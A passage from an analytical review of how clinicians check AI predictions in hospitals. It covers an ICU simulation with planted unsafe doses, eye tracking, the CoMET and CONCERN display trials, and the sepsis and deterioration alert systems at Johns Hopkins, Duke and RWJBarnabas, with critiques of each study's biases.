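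Senior help mattered most for the junior physicians. They stopped unsafe advice about as often as their seniors but asked for a second opinion in 70 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for seniors. Juniors did one or the other for 94 per cent of the unsafe recommendations, and seniors for 91 per cent. In the simulation, asking for help had no drawback and the senior doctor never had to come. On a real unit at night, the only consultant may be busy with another patient, leaving a junior doctor who would have asked for help to decide alone.

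### Where the physicians looked

Physicians wore eye-tracking glasses that recorded their fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. They made 960 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 700 when it was safe. They did not look significantly more at the explanations, the monitor or the chart when the advice was unsafe. Festor and colleagues conclude that the physicians noticed the strange dose but showed no outward sign of trying to work out what was wrong with it.

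The gaze results cover only half of the participants. For the other 19, the glasses could not find the pupils, the calibration failed or the connection dropped out. Seniors made up 32 per cent of those with usable data, compared with 55 per cent of the whole group, so the recordings give little evidence of how experienced physicians check advice.

The result for the explanations is especially weak. The companion paper reports an average of 94 fixations on the explanations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but the sample was too small to tell whether the difference was real. Each patient's explanations were identical whether the dose was safe or unsafe, so physicians had little to gain from studying them harder when the dose was unsafe. A better test would compare good, poor and missing explanations for both kinds of dose, as the companion paper proposes.

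Physicians' opinions of the explanations aren't conclusive either. They rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, but those who rated an explanation highly did not look at it more. The same group had found a similar mismatch in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), in which 86 intensive care doctors prescribed the same two drugs for patients described on a computer. The AI's advice shifted the fluid dose by 90 ml an hour without an explanation and by 85 ml with one. The doctors' reports of how useful the explanations were had no relation to how closely they followed the advice.

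Gaze is at best indirect evidence of checking. The physicians had studied the chart and monitor a few minutes earlier, so they could probably compare the AI's dose with the blood pressure from memory. More fixations on the AI screen may mean careful scrutiny, surprise, or just rereading an odd number. Blinking makes the fixations harder to interpret, because people usually blink less when they concentrate, and these physicians blinked about twice as often when looking at the AI's output as when looking at the chart, monitor and mannequin. Neither fixations nor blinking showed a clear relation to how much advice a physician took.

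For a display like RiskFix, which counts silence as agreement, eye tracking could still show whether anyone had looked at a prediction. But a glance would not prove that the clinician had checked the score against the patient's condition. The Imperial physicians had to carry a laptop in a backpack, which few nurses would wear for a whole shift. Festor and colleagues tried to estimate mental load from the eye recordings but found no significant link with the difficulty of the cases. They suggested adding a workload questionnaire.

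### Why they caught most of the errors

In the mammogram experiment, even very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mainly of nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. The Imperial physicians let through only 17 per cent of the unsafe doses. Blocking a dose is a different task from rating an image, but the difference in results is large enough to need an explanation.

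The unsafe doses were extreme, and the physicians had already chosen their own and had no time limit. The briefing also told them that the tool had done well on past data but that nobody had evaluated it prospectively. The researchers had planned such a warning from the start, according to the study's registry entry, Imperial College London's *Impact and Safety of AI in Decision Making in the ICU*.

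The study can only partly separate the first of these from the others. In all six cases, safe and unsafe, every physician chose a dose first, worked without a time limit and had heard the warning. These conditions therefore cannot by themselves explain why physicians stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. The doses must account for most of that gap. But the other conditions may have raised both figures, since a wary physician with time to think will stop more recommendations of both kinds. The study had no group without the warning, the first judgement or the unlimited time, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

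The simulation also can't show how physicians would respond to less extreme errors. The researchers chose extreme doses to find a lower limit for how often physicians follow dangerous advice. In the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, the poor advice was more plausible. Physicians chose the exact treatment that the model recommended 27 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for physicians without advice. The increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. This fits the idea that extreme doses are easier to reject, although the physicians in that experiment also worked from written cases and did not have to record their own plan first.

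For a prediction stream, this is the most important finding in the study. An intensive care physician knows roughly what dose of noradrenaline is too high, so they may recognize a bad recommendation immediately. But a risk score of 0.7 could be right for almost any patient in the unit, so the clinician has to go back to the patient to check it.

Making a judgement first probably helped, but other experiments suggest that it offers limited protection. It gave the radiologists who read dog X-rays an advantage of only four percentage points when the AI was wrong. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI. In about 7 per cent of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone went wrong after seeing an incorrect prediction. Few of them can have remembered their first answers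 after two weeks, so a physician who chose 0.10 a minute ago and now sees a far higher dose will notice the conflict more easily than they did.

The pathologists assessed half of the images under time pressure. This did not make these reversals more frequent, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth, and the experts relied more on the AI. If intensive care physicians react in the same way, a busy shift might not lead them to accept many more unsafe doses, but it could move their own doses closer to the AI's. The physicians with gaze data took an average of 5.4 minutes per patient, compared with about 80 seconds per case for doctors in the group's earlier computer experiment.

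A general warning is unlikely to explain the result alone, because planted errors lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan despite their AI training. The Imperial warning was specifically about the tool on the screen. It will be harder to repeat in practice, because by the time a hospital buys a model, someone will usually have tested it prospectively, and staff will hear that it works.

Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning physicians to eight groups, one for each combination of working with or without the warning, a time limit and a first judgement of their own. Each physician would see doses ranging from slightly to grossly wrong. The researchers could then find how wrong a dose must be before half of the physicians stop the advice, and measure how much a time limit or a reassuring briefing changes that point.

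## Risk displays that demand no response: the CoMET and CONCERN trials

Physicians in the Imperial simulation had to respond to every recommendation. No hospital could require that of staff whose screens update all day. A passive display shows staff a score without interrupting them or requiring a response, so a false score wastes little more than a glance. But the display can help a patient only if someone looks at it and does something they would not otherwise have done.

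Two large randomised trials have tested such displays in American hospitals, mostly on ordinary wards. The CoMET display made no difference to its trial's main outcome, but patients whose care teams saw the CONCERN display were less likely to die.

### Comets on a chart

CoMET stands for Continuous Monitoring of Event Trajectories. *Incidence of cardiac arrest following implementation of a predictive analytics display* (Spaeder, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the version in a children's intensive care unit at the University of Virginia. Each patient appears as a comet on a chart. The comet is further right when the risk of cardiovascular instability is higher, and further up when the risk of respiratory instability is higher. Its head shows the bed number and is large and bright red when the risk is high. Its tail traces the patient's scores over the previous three hours, so a long tail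 means the risk has changed quickly.

Each score is the patient's risk of an event over the next 12 hours divided by the unit's average risk, so a patient at average risk scores 1. If the average is 0.5 per cent, a score of 4 means a risk of 2 per cent, and 98 of every 100 patients with that score will have no event. A clinician who does not know the average cannot tell how worrying a score of 4 is.

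A list beside the chart ranks the patients by a combined score,

combined score = √(cardiovascular score² + respiratory score²).

A child with scores of 3.2 and 3.2 has a combined score of 4.5 and ranks above a child with scores of 4.2 and 1, whose combined score is 4.3. But the unit's rule calls for an evaluation when either score exceeds 4, which is true only of the second child. The ranking can therefore put a child who doesn't meet the rule for evaluation above one who does.

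### The trial on a cardiology floor

The Virginia researchers had reason to expect a benefit because, in an earlier trial with more than 3,000 babies of very low birth weight, displaying a risk score based on heart rate patterns reduced deaths by 20 per cent. In the protocol for the adult trial, *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)*, Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2021) point out that those babies were prone mainly to sepsis, whereas adults on a ward can deteriorate in many ways.

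The trial took place on an 85-bed floor for heart patients. The researchers divided its 56 rooms into 14 groups and planned to choose at random, every two months, which groups would have the display. Scores updated every 15 minutes. If a score rose by 2 or more within three hours, the guidelines suggested, but did not require, that a nurse assess the patient and consider calling a doctor or nurse practitioner. Based on past data, such a rise would happen two or three times per ward per day, or about once every three shifts for each nurse.

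The display was passive, but the researchers did a good deal to prompt clinicians to use it. Research coordinators were to bring up the display on ward rounds and discuss the trends, and nurses were to look at the scores whenever they took vital signs. Before the trial, the researchers held more than 50 teaching sessions and recruited 12 nurses and physicians to champion the system.

The main outcome was the number of hours without an emergency in the 21 days after admission. Emergencies were death, cardiac arrest, and unplanned intensive care transfer, intubation or surgery. Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*. Across 10,422 hospital visits, the display did not change the main outcome. Among patients who had an emergency, those in display beds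 had more emergency-free hours, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Keim-Malpass and colleagues report that clinicians moved 11 per cent of patients into or out of display beds, and that sicker patients tended to be moved into them. These transfers undermined the comparison. The analysis stopped following patients once they were moved, so it did not count what happened to them afterwards.

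As a simplified example, suppose a display has no effect, and the groups with and without it each start with 5,000 patients, 5 per cent of whom will deteriorate. Staff then move 300 patients with a 15 per cent risk out of the beds without the display before any of them deteriorate. Those beds lose 45 of their 250 deteriorations, and their rate falls from 5.0 to 4.4 per cent. The display group's rate stays at 5.0 per cent, so the display looks harmful. If the display instead prevented one deterioration in eight, its group's rate would also fall to 4.4 per cent, and it would seem to have no effect.

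The researchers had expected to lose 11 per cent of patients, partly because some rooms would switch groups during a patient's stay, and had planned the trial's size accordingly. Extra patients make up for random losses, but they cannot correct the bias introduced when staff selectively removed the sickest patients from the comparison. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) rate the CoMET trial at high risk of bias for this reason in their review of randomised trials, *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*.

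The choice of outcome may also have made the CoMET display look less effective than it was. In the protocol's example, a patient who has an emergency transfer to intensive care in hour 26 is counted as having 25 hours free of emergencies. If a doctor sees a rising score and transfers a patient at hour 40 instead of hour 46, the patient may benefit, but the analysis counts six fewer emergency-free hours.

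The trial is therefore weak evidence that CoMET does not work, but better evidence that displaying a score on the wall, with plenty of teaching, does not produce a benefit large enough to detect despite these problems.

### The same display in children's intensive care

Spaeder and colleagues compared cardiac arrests in their 24-bed unit during the 18 months before it began using CoMET and during a later 18-month period, leaving out the first three months of use. The unit had 26 arrests in 8,658 patient days before and 25 in 10,409 afterwards, a fall from 3.0 to 2.4 per 1,000 patient days. At the earlier rate, the second period would have had about 31 arrests, and a difference of six could easily be due to chance.

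Arrests in which staff could not restart the heart fell from 1.4 to 0.4 per 1,000 patient days (from about 12 arrests to about 4), a statistically significant difference. Spaeder and colleagues suggest that the warnings may have helped staff prepare for risky procedures, such as putting in a breathing tube. But the share of children with an arrest who later died in the unit did not differ between the periods. The study also had no comparison unit, so anything else that changed in those years could have contributed to the fall, and the analysis did not adjust for the children's age or illness.

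The report also provides little evidence about passive displays, because this unit required a response. If a score passed 4 or rose by 2 within three hours, staff had to alert a physician or advanced practice provider, who had to evaluate the child. At least one score passed 4 about 21 times a day, nearly once per bed. Spaeder and colleagues could not measure how often staff followed the rule or how much work it caused.

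The unit also required the bedside nurse to validate the hourly average of a child's scores before it entered the electronic record. The report doesn't include how often nurses rejected a score, which would have been a useful measure of how well they checked.

### CONCERN, a score built from nurses' behaviour

CONCERN stands for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs (registered nurses). It predicts deterioration from signs of worry in what nurses do, whereas most deterioration models use signs of trouble in the patient's body. According to *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2025), a nurse may have noticed something if they measure vital signs every two hours when the rules require it every six, or withhold a heart drug because the patient's pulse is 60 instead of the usual 90. Nurses also write their concerns in the record, but other staff rarely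 look at these notes, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*.

Every hour, the model uses the last 24 hours of records to predict deterioration in the next 24. A green, yellow or red icon then appears beside the patient's name in the list that nurses and doctors see when they log in. Clinicians can double-click it to see the factors behind the score, the underlying data and a trend covering up to 72 hours.

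*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024), the trial's preprint, calls the icon a "non-interruptive alert". The hospitals kept their existing rules for calling for help, so a red icon created no new duty to respond. CONCERN was therefore a passive display, although staff could hardly avoid seeing it in the patient list, which they open to do almost anything else.

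The trial ran for one year at each of two health systems and randomly assigned 74 units in four hospitals to show the icon or not. It included 60,893 hospital stays, with 181 deaths in the 33,024 stays with the icon (0.55 per cent) and 265 in the 27,869 without it (0.95 per cent). After adjustment for factors including age, other illnesses and time in intensive care, the risk of death was 35.6 per cent lower with the icon (95 per cent confidence interval 22 to 47 per cent). NEJM Journal Watch puts the raw difference at one fewer death for every 250 patients.

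The adjustment for intensive care matters because random assignment put twelve intensive care units in the group without the icon and nine in the group with it. This imbalance may be why the raw figures show a larger reduction, of about 42 per cent.

A reduction of a third is a very large effect for a coloured dot, and the way the trial counted deaths leaves some room for doubt. The figures of 0.55 and 0.95 per cent include only deaths that were the patient's first bad event. If a patient had sepsis, a cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer to intensive care and then died, the analysis counted only the earlier event.

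That would not matter if the icon had left the other events alone, but unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9 per cent. On the adjusted figures, the icon group had about 100 fewer first-event deaths than expected and about 100 more transfers:

181 × (1 / 0.644 − 1) ≈ 100 fewer deaths

505 × (1 − 1 / 1.249) ≈ 101 more transfers.

In the worst case, the icon prevented no deaths, and the extra patients transferred all died in intensive care instead of on the ward. That is unlikely, because many patients survive intensive care, and a warning is supposed to help by getting them there sooner. But the benefit could be well below a third. Counting all deaths, including those after a transfer, would be a fairer measure.

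The exclusions could also have favoured the icon. The analysis left out patients who had received a do-not-resuscitate or comfort-care-only order before any of the counted events. A red icon might prompt a doctor to discuss such an order with a dying patient sooner, and that patient's death would then not be counted. Random assignment would not prevent this bias, because the icon itself can influence who is excluded.

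Rossetti and colleagues first reported that hospital stays were 11.2 per cent shorter with the icon, although their adjusted ratio of 0.914 implies 8.6 per cent. Yin and colleagues cite a 2026 correction that puts the ratio at 0.96, a reduction of 4 per cent, but still describe the risk of death as lower. Sepsis was 7.5 per cent less common with the icon, and cardiac arrests and readmissions did not differ significantly.

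### Why the results differed

| | CoMET ward trial | CONCERN trial |
|---|---|---|
| Information in the score | Heart monitor signals, vital signs, laboratory results | What nurses record, how often and when |
| Refresh interval | 15 minutes | 1 hour |
| Form of display | Comets on ward monitors; hourly score in the record | Coloured icon in the patient list |
| Training | Over 50 sessions; coordinators on rounds | Presentations, pocket cards, posters, trained colleagues |
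| Setting | One cardiology floor | 74 units in four hospitals, 21 of them intensive care |
| Patients who changed beds | Dropped from the analysis at the move | Counted by the unit where they spent most of the shift |
| Main result | No change in hours without an emergency | Fewer first-event deaths |

CoMET updated four times as often as CONCERN, and its researchers trained clinicians at least as intensively, so neither faster updates nor more training can explain CONCERN's better result.

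The design of the trials probably explains part of the difference, and this explanation has the most direct evidence. Patients moved between units in the CONCERN trial too, but Rossetti and colleagues kept them in the main analysis and assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. They also randomised whole units, whereas on the CoMET trial's cardiology floor, beds with and without the display were a few doors apart, so staff could use what they had learned from CoMET on patients without it. An earlier transfer to intensive care counted as a failure in the CoMET trial, but in the CONCERN trial it could only lower the count of deaths. The two trials' results might have been more similar if both had counted all deaths.

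How much new information a score gives clinicians may also matter. CoMET's score does carry some information. *Predictive analytics characterize cardiovascular function and outcomes following cardiac surgery* found that scores rose significantly in the 12 hours before cardiac arrest. In the ward trial, patients whose score spiked stayed in hospital for 6.8 days on average, compared with 3.4 for the others, although a longer stay also gives a score more time to spike. But much of the score comes from signals that staff on a cardiology floor already watch. CONCERN shows doctors that a nurse is behaving as if worried, which they would probably not have seen otherwise.

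For the nurse, the same score is close to circular. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient takes more measurements, the icon turns red, and the red icon seems to confirm the unease. A nurse who treats the icon as an independent opinion will become too confident. The cardiothoracic staff whom Barry and colleagues interviewed wanted a system that could out-think them, whereas CONCERN mostly conveys a nurse's concern to the rest of the team. That may be exactly what the team needs, but it makes the score a poor check on the nurse's own judgment.

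A green icon is riskier because the model may rate a patient as low risk when an overstretched nurse has not had time to take extra measurements. A doctor who relies on the icon could then make an error of omission by overlooking a patient whom nobody has examined properly.

The icon could also change the behaviour it measures, because nurses who see a red icon may observe the patient more often, which would keep the icon red. The researchers foresaw that nurses' documentation might change and planned a new version of the model every three months. After a check at the first health system, they decided no update was necessary and used the same version throughout.

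The form of the display is a plausible explanation, but neither trial tested it. A clinician has to read a comet's position on two axes and remember which bed it belongs to, whereas the CONCERN icon appears beside the patient's name when a doctor is choosing whose record to open. Researchers would have to show the same score in both formats to find out whether this difference matters. The effect of the setting is equally hard to judge. A cardiology floor with heart monitors may have less to gain from another warning than a general ward, but the CoMET trial included no general wards.

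Yin and colleagues pooled randomised trials of predictive models used outside intensive care, leaving out CONCERN. The odds of death with the models were 1.22 times those under usual care (95 per cent credible interval 0.61 to 2.31), so the models could have either reduced or increased deaths. Yin and colleagues rate their confidence in this estimate as very low. CONCERN's result is therefore a promising exception that other hospitals still need to reproduce.

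### How long a warning waits

A passive display delays warnings by an amount that depends mostly on how often people look. If the score updates every R hours and a clinician looks every T hours, the average time between a change in the patient's data and somebody seeing the new score is roughly

(R + T) / 2.

If a nurse looks at the score when taking vital signs every four hours, the average delay is 2.5 hours with hourly updates and just over 2.1 hours with updates every 15 minutes. Quadrupling the update rate therefore saves only about 22 minutes. Either delay may be acceptable for a model that predicts the next 24 hours, but both are too long for a child who will arrest within the hour.

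A passive display therefore suits problems that develop slowly and screens that staff open often. It works poorly for minute-by-minute predictions in intensive care unless something else draws attention to a sudden rise in risk.

Clinicians who look at a prediction also do not always act on it. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) followed general ward patients whose risk score had triggered an alert that staff were free to ignore. Clinicians reassessed or treated 48.4 per cent of the 2,906 patients within 24 hours. Cardiac arrest was about half as common among these patients as among the rest (1.06 against 2.07 per cent), but the researchers grouped patients by what clinicians did, not at random. A patient whose heart stopped before anyone could react would have been counted in the group that received no response, which makes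 responding look more effective than it was.

Evidence from intensive care is limited. CONCERN included 21 intensive care units, but its main result combines them with 53 other units. Intensive care nurses already observe every patient closely, so an extra measurement may be a weaker sign that they are worried. Unplanned transfer to intensive care, the event that rose most clearly with the icon, also has little relevance to patients who are already there. The CONCERN result is a reason to test a passive display in intensive care, but it is not enough to justify relying on one.

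## Alerts that someone must answer: three hospital systems

A warning on a passive display can go unseen for hours. To avoid that delay, some hospitals send an alert to a particular person or team and expect an answer. They then have to decide who should check the prediction. Among three American systems, the job went to the clinician treating the patient in the first, a nurse elsewhere in the hospital in the second, and the team that responds to emergencies in the third. The first two deal only with sepsis, and hospitals were already using both in 2018. Most of the evidence comes from emergency departments and ordinary wards.

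### TREWS: the treating clinician answers

Johns Hopkins researchers built TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, to find signs of sepsis in electronic records. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a community hospital where TREWS replaced a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met two general criteria for inflammation and one for a failing organ. The treating clinician reviewed the TREWS alert and confirmed or dismissed it.

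Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS screened 469,419 patient visits, about 2 per cent of which involved sepsis. A physician or advanced practice provider evaluated 89 per cent of its alerts. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13 per cent of alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. The models and hospitals differ, and "acknowledged" may not mean the same as "evaluated". A recorded evaluation also doesn't prove that anyone went to look at the patient.

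Adams and colleagues' 2022 study of deaths included 6,877 patients with sepsis. Patients whose clinician confirmed the alert within three hours were less likely to die than the others. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, gives the adjusted difference as 3.3 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), or 18.7 per cent in relative terms. It warns that other differences between the patients may explain part of this, because nobody randomised the clinicians' responses.

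*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, also from 2026, describes the study less carefully, as a "prospective multisite trial", which readers could easily take to mean a randomised one. TREWS was running for all of these patients, and the clinicians' behaviour determined which of the two groups each patient fell into. Scientific American reported that Suchi Saria, who led the research, also founded Bayesian Health, the company that developed TREWS further. Both 2026 papers still rely on the 2022 study for evidence of the system's effect on deaths.

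### Sepsis Watch: a nurse reviews and telephones

Duke University Hospital introduced Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in 2018. Nurses from the hospital's rapid response team, which treats patients who suddenly get worse, used a tablet to monitor a list of emergency patients sorted by risk of sepsis. When a patient's risk was high, the nurse read the patient's record and phoned the emergency doctor. If the doctor agreed that the patient probably had sepsis, the nurse used the tablet to track whether treatment was on schedule.

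This arrangement spares the doctor the alerts that the nurse can rule out. But the nurse cannot see the patient and has to judge the prediction mostly from the same record the model used. If a wrong blood pressure reading raised the score, the nurse will see the same wrong reading, while the doctor can measure the patient's blood pressure again.

Sendak and colleagues (2020) describe how the hospital designed and introduced Sepsis Watch, but do not report whether fewer patients died. Valan and colleagues (2025) later tested the model on stored records from another health system. Such a test can show how well the model ranks patients, but not whether the telephone calls help patients.

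Better evidence on the outcomes of remote review comes from a different system. In a 2020 study by Escobar and colleagues, nurses working remotely reviewed deterioration alerts that ward staff did not see, and deaths fell. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, the Korean study of ward patients, argues that the improvement can't be credited to the model alone because the hospitals also reorganised their teams and added staff.

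### RWJBarnabas: the response team gets the alert

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, uses the Epic Deterioration Index, a score from 0 to 100 that comes with Epic's electronic record. The index combines 31 items, including vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age, and updates every 15 minutes. When a patient's score reaches about 60, the software messages the rapid response team's phones.

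RWJBarnabas alerts the rapid response team rather than the bedside nurse or attending doctor to limit administrative work and avoid delays, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*. The message includes the main reason for the alert, so the team has something specific to check. The software sends no message if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or a sepsis alert in the past six hours (Pennic, 2026, *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*).

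The study of this system, published in *NEJM AI* in July 2026, covered 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals that adopted the alerts at different times. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports that 23.1 per cent of high-risk patients died before the alerts were adopted and 18.6 per cent afterwards. After adjustment for risk, the odds of death were 18 per cent lower. The response team visited high-risk patients during 37.5 per cent of their hospital stays, up from 25.3 per cent, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

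Even with automatic messages, more than 60 per cent of high-risk stays had no visit from the team. The blocking rules explain some of these. In others, a team member may have read the message and decided the patient did not need a visit. RWJBarnabas Health's announcement does not include the number of messages or the teams' response times, so it's hard to tell how much checking took place.

The additional visits are unlikely to account for the whole fall in deaths. An 18 per cent reduction in the odds would lower a death rate of 23.1 per cent to about 19.8 per cent. If the benefit came only from visits that would not otherwise have happened, the share of those patients whose lives the teams saved would be

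(23.1 − 19.8) / (37.5 − 25.3) ≈ 0.27.

If the additional visits alone explained the lower death rate, the teams would have had to save about 27 of every 100 additional patients they visited, but only 23 of every 100 high-risk patients had been dying. That is possible only if the additional patients were sicker than average and the teams saved nearly all of those who would have died. More likely, the teams also reached some of their usual patients sooner, or something other than the visits lowered the death rate.

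RWJBarnabas Health credits the improvement to a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and messages to the teams. Andy Anderson, the group's chief medical officer and a co-author of the study, told Southwick (2026), in *Using AI to find patients who are getting sicker quicker*, that the project also led the group to standardise its response teams and staff them around the clock. Having a full team at night could save lives even without a model.

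Because the hospitals introduced the alerts at different times, a single event affecting all of them at once could not explain a fall in deaths at each hospital when its own alerts began. But the first pilot began in May 2023 and the whole group was using the system by March 2024, which left little time to compare hospitals with and without it. The staggered introduction also cannot separate the effect of the alerts from the effects of training and staffing changes that arrived with them.

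The make-up of the high-risk group could also have changed. If trained nurses measured vital signs more often, the index would detect more brief spikes, and the high-risk group would also include some moderately ill patients it previously excluded. The group's death rate would then fall even if nobody's care improved. An earlier result from the pilot is more exposed to this problem. Becker's Hospital Review reported a 27 per cent fall in deaths among patients transferred to intensive care, but transferring patients earlier, when they are less ill, can lower that rate without preventing any deaths.

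Perry (2026), in *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*, quotes the researchers calling for studies of which features of response teams lead to successful rescues. The 11 hospitals would be a reasonable place to study this, since they range from large academic centres to community hospitals without trainees.

### Why answered alerts can look better than they are

One clear advantage of the RWJBarnabas comparison over the TREWS study is that it counts all high-risk patients, whether or not anyone responded. Comparing answered alerts with unanswered ones can make a useless response look effective, because clinicians may answer alerts first for patients they can help.

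Suppose TREWS flags 1,000 patients with sepsis. Of these, 600 have an obvious infection that antibiotics usually cure, and 10 per cent of them die. The other 400 have advanced cancer or several failing organs, and 30 per cent of them die. Clinicians promptly confirm the alert for 70 per cent of the first group and for 50 per cent of the second, whose diagnosis is less plain. Assume that prompt confirmation makes no difference to survival.

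| | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt answer | 420 + 200 = 620 | 42 + 60 = 102 | 16.5% |
| No prompt answer | 180 + 200 = 380 | 18 + 60 = 78 | 20.5% |

In this example, patients whose alerts are answered promptly are 20 per cent less likely to die, slightly more than the 18.7 per cent in the real study, even though answering has no effect. Adjusting for severity would remove this difference if the records fully captured severity. In Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*, Roy Adams said the team had tried to control for as many factors as possible. But a doctor's impression that a patient is too frail to benefit may not be in the record.

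Staffing could have a similar effect. Freethink notes that patients whose alerts went unanswered for more than three hours may have had a smaller or overwhelmed care team. Such a team might also give antibiotics late and miss a falling blood pressure, so the slow response could be a sign of poor care without causing it.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction. If clinicians answer alerts first for the patients who look closest to death, those patients will die more often, and answering will seem less useful than it was. The direction depends on how clinicians choose which alerts to answer first, which varies between hospitals and probably between shifts.

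The Korean cardiac arrest study, published in January 2026, also grouped patients by whether staff responded, and the problem is easier to see there. The hospital's response team of five intensivists and five nurses worked only from 07:00 to 18:00 on non-holiday weekdays. That is at most 55 of the 168 hours in a week, so if alerts came evenly, about two-thirds came outside the team's hours. The paper acknowledges that many patients in the group without a response were admitted when the team was off duty.

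Patients who got no response were also older and had worse risk scores at admission. At the time of the alert, however, patients who got a response had slightly more abnormal vital signs. The analysis adjusted for age, sex, department, season, weekday of admission and an early warning score at admission. It did not adjust for the hour of the alert or the patient's condition at that moment, and the researchers could not collect data on other illnesses.

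They calculated an E-value to test whether a factor missing from the analysis could explain the result. It was 3.1, meaning that the factor would need a risk ratio of at least 3.1 with both the response and cardiac arrest to produce the observed association by itself. A risk ratio of only 1.5 with both would be enough to make the result statistically uncertain. An alert at night could easily be that strongly linked to getting no response, but whether it is as strongly linked to cardiac arrest is unknown.

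Arrests that came before anyone could respond also skew the comparison. There were 31 arrests among the 1,497 patients without a response and 15 among the 1,409 with one. If ten of the 31 came too soon for anyone to act, leaving those patients out would lower the arrest rate without a response from 2.1 to 1.4 per cent, compared with 1.1 per cent with one. The survival curves make this worse because they measure time from the alert for patients without a response but from the response for the others, which leaves out the hours those others survived while waiting.

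The study also found that adverse outcomes were ten times as common when staff intervened 20 to 24 hours after the alert as when they intervened within four hours. The delay may not have caused this difference, because staff who step in after 22 hours may be responding to a patient who has just collapsed. Some of the researchers work for VUNO, which makes the score. A randomised trial, in which hospitals switch to the system one after another, is under way in Korea.

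### Comparing patients by alert, whatever the response

Researchers can avoid this trap by comparing patients according to whether the system sent an alert. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study of 2,740 adults in four wards of a New York hospital. The software created alerts for two groups of patients but sent them to clinicians for only one group, so each patient stayed in the same group whatever the clinicians did. The groups were not randomised, so they may have differed in other ways.

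In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) came close to randomisation without running a trial. At Stanford Hospital, the same Epic index alerted the patient's nurse and physician when it reached 65, and the two were then supposed to meet and go through a checklist of possible causes. A patient whose highest score is 64.8 is probably much like one who reaches 65.2, but only the second triggers an alert. A sudden change in outcomes at 65 is therefore good evidence of the alert's effect.

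At that threshold, the alert was associated with a fall of 10.4 percentage points in the share of patients who had a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest (95 per cent confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). Before the hospital introduced the alerts, there was no clear jump in this share at a score of 65, which supports the method. The result is still fragile, because it became uncertain when Gallo and colleagues included patients with scores more than nine points from the threshold. It also applies only to patients with scores near 65, not to the sickest.

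Stanford estimated that deaths fell by 0.4 points, with an interval from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 5.6. That interval is too wide to confirm or rule out a benefit of the size RWJBarnabas reports, about 3.3 points after adjustment.

Stanford counted a rapid response call as a bad outcome that the nurse and physician were trying to prevent, while RWJBarnabas used the call as the treatment. If Stanford had adopted the RWJBarnabas system, its main outcome would probably have got worse, even if more patients had survived. Comparing deaths from any cause would be a fairer test of the two ways of assigning the work.

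### Who does the extra work

Giving the alerts to a dedicated reviewer may only move the burden, and counting alerts misses much of the reviewer's work. For their ethnography *Repairing Innovation* (2020), Elish and Watkins studied the Sepsis Watch nurses and found that the nurses did a good deal of work that the system's design had not spelled out. They read up on a patient before telephoning so that they could answer the doctor's questions, and they tried to call when the doctor would have time to listen. They also had to be tactful, because they were telling an emergency doctor what might be wrong with a patient they had never seen.

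*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes what it is like for a nurse to receive such a call. The report, written for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, opens with a fictional nurse whose shift combines the experiences of real nurses. While she is checking a patient in one room, a remote "virtual nurse", whose name and location she never learns, tells her to go to another patient who might fall. Later, she looks for errors in AI-written summaries. By morning, she has dealt with at least eight kinds of AI.

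The story shows how alerts from several systems can reach one person, but because it is a composite, it can't show how often this happens or how much time it takes. Wells and Park also found that hospitals often expect nurses to use AI tools without telling them who is responsible for a tool's mistakes. Responsibility is harder to assign when a remote nurse reviews the alerts first. If that nurse dismisses a correct alert, the bedside nurse never learns of it, so the hospital should decide beforehand who is responsible for the result.

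The case for a reviewer is that moving work can be worthwhile even if the total does not fall. Suppose a bedside clinician needs c minutes to deal with an alert. A reviewer spends r minutes on each one and passes on a share f. The total time falls only if

r < (1 − f) × c.

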